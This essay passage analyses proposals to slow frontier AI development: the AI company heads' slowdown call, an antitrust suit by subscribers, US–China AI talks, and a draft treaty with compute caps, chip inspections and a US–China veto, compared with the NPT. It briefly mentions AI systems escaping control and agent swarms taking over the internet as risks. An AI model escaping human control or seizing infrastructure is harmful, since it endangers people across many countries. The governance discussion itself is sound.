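American export rules restrict other countries' access to AI but mostly leave American developers free to continue developing it. An agreement among the leading developers or governments could restrict the leaders too, which would make the monopoly charge harder to sustain.

In September 2026 the heads of four leading AI companies called for slower development, and two weeks later the American and Chinese governments set up talks on AI risk. Neither step has so far limited anyone's AI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group, has proposed a much stricter agreement. It fears that superintelligence, or AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis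 and colleagues, 2025), by the institute's researchers, contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other states could join.

| | Companies' call | US–China talks | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Nobody formally | The two governments, by political promise | Every party, including the United States and China |
| Who may keep developing | Everyone, with the four companies going slower | Everyone | Nobody above a fixed size of training run |
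| What outsiders receive | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | AI chips under inspection if they join, almost none if they refuse |
| Who can change the terms | The companies | The two governments | The United States and China, each with a veto |

### Companies that want to slow down together

A company that slows down alone expects its rivals to overtake it. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that a slowdown might benefit the world if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). In July senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research.

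Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September. He wrote that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). He also asked for independent auditors and global rules. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed that the pace should be slower. All four companies took this position within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

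The monopoly charge does not fit a voluntary slowdown well, because companies outside the group could use the time to catch up and the leaders would give up part of their advantage. The charge would be fairer if the leaders' safety standards became law for everyone, because a small newcomer would then have to pass audits designed for much larger companies.

American customers made a related charge within a week. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them in a federal court in California, hoping to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that subscribers get less for their money if the main competitors agree to progress more slowly than competition would make them (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). They object to a private agreement, but not to one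 company choosing to slow down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law.

The subscribers may find it hard to prove that there was an agreement. Antitrust law lets competitors share an opinion as long as they do not agree to hold back, and the subscribers rely largely on what executives said in public on a single day, along with the July statement.

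Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem and wrote that the government could help by mediating talks between the companies or at least by issuing a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law. Even if the government granted the waiver Amodei proposed, it might not cover an agreement to slow down AI development.

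The subscribers' lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among the most powerful companies determine how safe it is. He does not dispute the danger, so his complaint is about who makes the rules. Congress could answer that complaint for Americans by granting an exemption with conditions, but people in Brazil or India would have no vote on those conditions.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

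Trump and Xi met at the White House in late September 2026. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Their announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government called it AI. The White House had said that the two leaders agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

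Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the plans in a speech on 10 November. The US and China would compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). They made no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week after the speech, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

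Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said American developers needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

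The closest nuclear precedent for the incident channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963. Like the hotline, the channel requires nothing of other states, so they can complain only that nobody consulted them. But an AI system that escapes control in one country could do damage in many others, and their governments would want the warning too. Washington and Beijing could easily pass alerts on to them.

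Some Americans think the two powers are already restraining each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project with cyberattacks, or possibly strikes on its data centres. In their strategy, states would also use AI to strengthen their economies and armies, and keep the capabilities most useful for weapons away from "rogue actors".

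This deterrence applies to every state in principle, but a state must be able to sabotage a rival and withstand the response, as the superpowers can. A smaller country with a good laboratory could lose its data centre and be unable to retaliate, which would give it a complaint about unequal security much like Iran's. Somebody also has to decide who counts as rogue, and Wang Bingnan objected in 1963 to Kennedy making that kind of decision.

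### A treaty that starts with two governments

Campaigners have borrowed from the NPT before. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) took principles from it and from the Chemical Weapons Convention for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The institute's 2025 draft is more detailed. It limits the amount of arithmetic that developers use to train a model, which they count in floating-point operations (FLOP):

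- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about three times that.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
- Anyone may train below 10²² FLOP without asking.

To enforce these limits, governments would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so smaller clusters are too slow to matter much.

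The draft also bans some AI research, because better methods would let developers train more capable models within a fixed computing limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that each year, training a model to a given level takes a third as much computing as the year before. At that rate, after three years a developer at the limit could match a model that would have needed 27 times as much computing at the start.

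The draft sets equal limits for all parties and acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead. Control over the treaty is far less equal. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would set policy by consensus and appoint the head of the technical body that runs the system. Either member could veto that body's decisions. Other parties might join the council's discussions by invitation. A mid-sized training run anywhere in the coalition, such as at a university in São Paulo, would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

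Scher and colleagues argue that a council with few members reflects where power over AI lies and can change the rules quickly. They expect the council to grow, and they compare it to the "NPT's Board of Governors", but that board belongs to the IAEA and has 35 members.

A state that refused to join would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. It could still rent computing power inside the coalition under monitoring, although the draft suggests that members could end that access too. If it tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the work by other means. India's suppliers cut off its nuclear trade, but the NPT did not require anyone to help stop its programme.

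### Which nuclear rules would work for AI

#### A cut-off date

The NPT could define nuclear-weapon states by a cutoff date because a nuclear explosion is a single event that others can detect. AI has no such event, and one developer can overtake another within months. The strongest models also belong to companies, which can merge, move or lose their staff, so a cutoff date would be a poor guide to which countries have the technology.

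The institute's draft nevertheless contains a kind of cut-off. Companies could keep running models they trained before the treaty took effect, including those above its limit, of which there were already 50 to 100 by mid-2025. A laboratory that had not trained such a model before the treaty took effect could not do so until it ended. This would hurt latecomers less than the NPT's cut-off date did, because developers have published many of these models for anyone to copy.

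#### Inspections of some parties only

The NPT's unequal inspections follow from its unequal duties. Inspectors have little to check in a state that is allowed to build any number of bombs. If an AI agreement set the same training limit for every party, every party would need inspections, because neither Washington nor Beijing would accept the other's word.

The concentrated chip supply would help. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI processors. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines needed to produce them. Scher and colleagues think it is easy to find a data centre with 100,000 chips but may be very difficult to find one with fewer than 100.

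Inspectors who find the chips would also have to determine how they are being used, because the same chips can answer a hospital's questions or train a dangerous model. The researchers think reliable devices for doing this might take two to five more years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to spend long periods in private data centres and see code that the owners regard as a trade secret. The theft of a model is also harder to detect than the theft of plutonium, because the thief makes a copy and leaves the original in place.

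#### Shared benefits

The NPT promised civil nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. The draft treaty similarly offers its members chips and continued use of existing AI. Companies can share AI more safely than suppliers could share reactors, because a customer can use a model over the internet without possessing it. But the supplier can then cut off access, as happened to foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Customers can also copy some of a model's capability by training a weaker model on its answers.

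AI's general economic use makes the promise more valuable and harder to keep. Few countries needed nuclear explosives to dig canals, but most want AI in their offices, schools and armies.

#### Required ratifiers

An AI treaty needs both leading powers, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might last six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it might last a couple of years. Requiring more states to ratify the treaty would let each of them block it, as India could block the CTBT.

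Some governments could hold up the treaty whether or not it listed them, because the chips cannot be made without their companies. Taiwan is the most difficult case, since China does not recognise its government. The draft suggests copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. If governments follow Winter-Levy's advice on supply chains, then the later negotiations start, the more governments may be able to hold up a treaty.

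#### Review conferences

The NPT's members meet every five years, which is far too slow for AI. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, they would be more than 240 times as efficient by the first conference. The draft lets the head of the technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China approve it. A treaty could allow rapid changes, which are probably unavoidable, and still give ordinary members the regular occasion they would need to question the two powers and refuse their consent.

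#### Later exemptions

The institute's draft would exempt activities such as safety tests, medical technology and self-driving cars. This seems fairer than the nuclear suppliers' exemption for one country, India, because any member could qualify. But the technical body would decide what was safe, subject to the American and Chinese vetoes.

If the researchers are right about superintelligence, exempting a favoured country would also be more dangerous than under the NPT. The NPT survived four more states getting the bomb, but they think a single superintelligence, whoever built it, could be as bad as a large nuclear war. If they are wrong, the penalties for holdouts under their treaty would be far too severe. A government's view of the proposal therefore depends heavily on whether it believes their prediction, which it would have to judge partly on evidence held by foreign companies.

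### The case for starting small

Most countries have no developer near the frontier, so their signatures would at first do little to make AI safer, and waiting for them could take years. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello. Three governments settled the text of the partial test ban in under two weeks in July 1963, after giving up on a ban that covered underground tests. The NPT took nearly three years from the first American draft to signature.

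Delay would also make an AI treaty harder to enforce. There would be more chips in more places, and governments might build secret data centres. If a later model could cause a catastrophe just by being run, inspectors would have to control its use as well as its training. Insisting that everyone join at the start can even favour the leaders, because they keep developing while the others negotiate.

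A small group could begin with measures that need little trust. The draft includes a staged version that starts with transparency between governments and adds limits later. It also suggests that governments could declare data centres with more than 100,000 chips within ten days, and those with more than 10,000 in the following thirty. Inspectors would get practice on the sites that matter most, and governments would learn whether the checks worked before asking others to rely on them.

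The founders of such an agreement don't have to keep a privilege for themselves. Two governments that stop their own largest training runs reduce the danger to everyone, and they have a much better answer to the monopoly charge than the nuclear powers had in 1968. But if they restrict outsiders first and promise to restrain themselves later, outsiders may have lost the means to object by the time they can tell whether the promise has been kept.

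### A pause and a licence

In a hypothetical case, the leading developers have trained models with 10²⁶ FLOP. A laboratory in Tavia, a country outside their group, has reached 10²⁵ FLOP and plans to reach 10²⁶ next year. One of the leading developers is based in a neighbouring country that Tavia fears.

Suppose the leading governments propose a pause in which nobody, including their own companies, may train a new model above 10²⁵ FLOP. The leaders keep their old models, which were trained with ten times that much computing, so they stay ahead. If the ban on research holds, the gap does not grow. If the ban fails and methods become three times as efficient each year, Tavia's laboratory can match the leaders' old models in just over two years without breaking the limit.

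Now suppose they instead propose a licence that lets the current leaders train larger models if they pass safety audits, while everyone else must stop at 10²⁵. If the leaders triple their computing each year, their advantage over Tavia grows from tenfold to ninetyfold in two years. Better methods do not help Tavia catch up, because the leaders have them too.

Tavia could complain about both the pause and the licence, since it wrote neither and its neighbour has the better model. It could reasonably accept the pause in return for a vote on the rules, inspections it trusts and access to the leaders' existing models. The same concessions would not make the licence safe for Tavia, because its neighbour would keep pulling further ahead. Trivedi made the same distinction in 1967, when he asked the nuclear powers to stop making weapons but would have let them keep the ones they had.

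There is a serious case for the licence, since the leaders may refuse any pause and audited development by four companies is safer than unaudited development by ten. Tavia would also suffer if another laboratory made a fatal mistake, so it has some interest in keeping the number of laboratories small, as Nye argued about nuclear states. But these reasons support licensing careful developers, and the first developers are not necessarily careful. If Tavia's laboratory could pass the same audit, it should be able to get the same licence. The leaders would then have to accept another competitor, and their response would show how much they cared about safety and how much about their lead.

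Tavia's answers would also help show its motive. If it rejected the licence but accepted the pause without being offered anything else, unequal treatment was probably its reason. If it rejected both and went ahead with the training run it had already planned, it was probably using the monopoly charge as a justification. If it accepted the licence in exchange for cheap access to the leaders' models, it was bargaining.

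The leaders might enforce the limit on Tavia's laboratory by withholding chips, without waiting for Tavia's consent. India could build its own reactors when suppliers cut it off, but Tavia could not quickly replace TSMC or ASML. It would then have good reason to start paying for a chip industry of its own.
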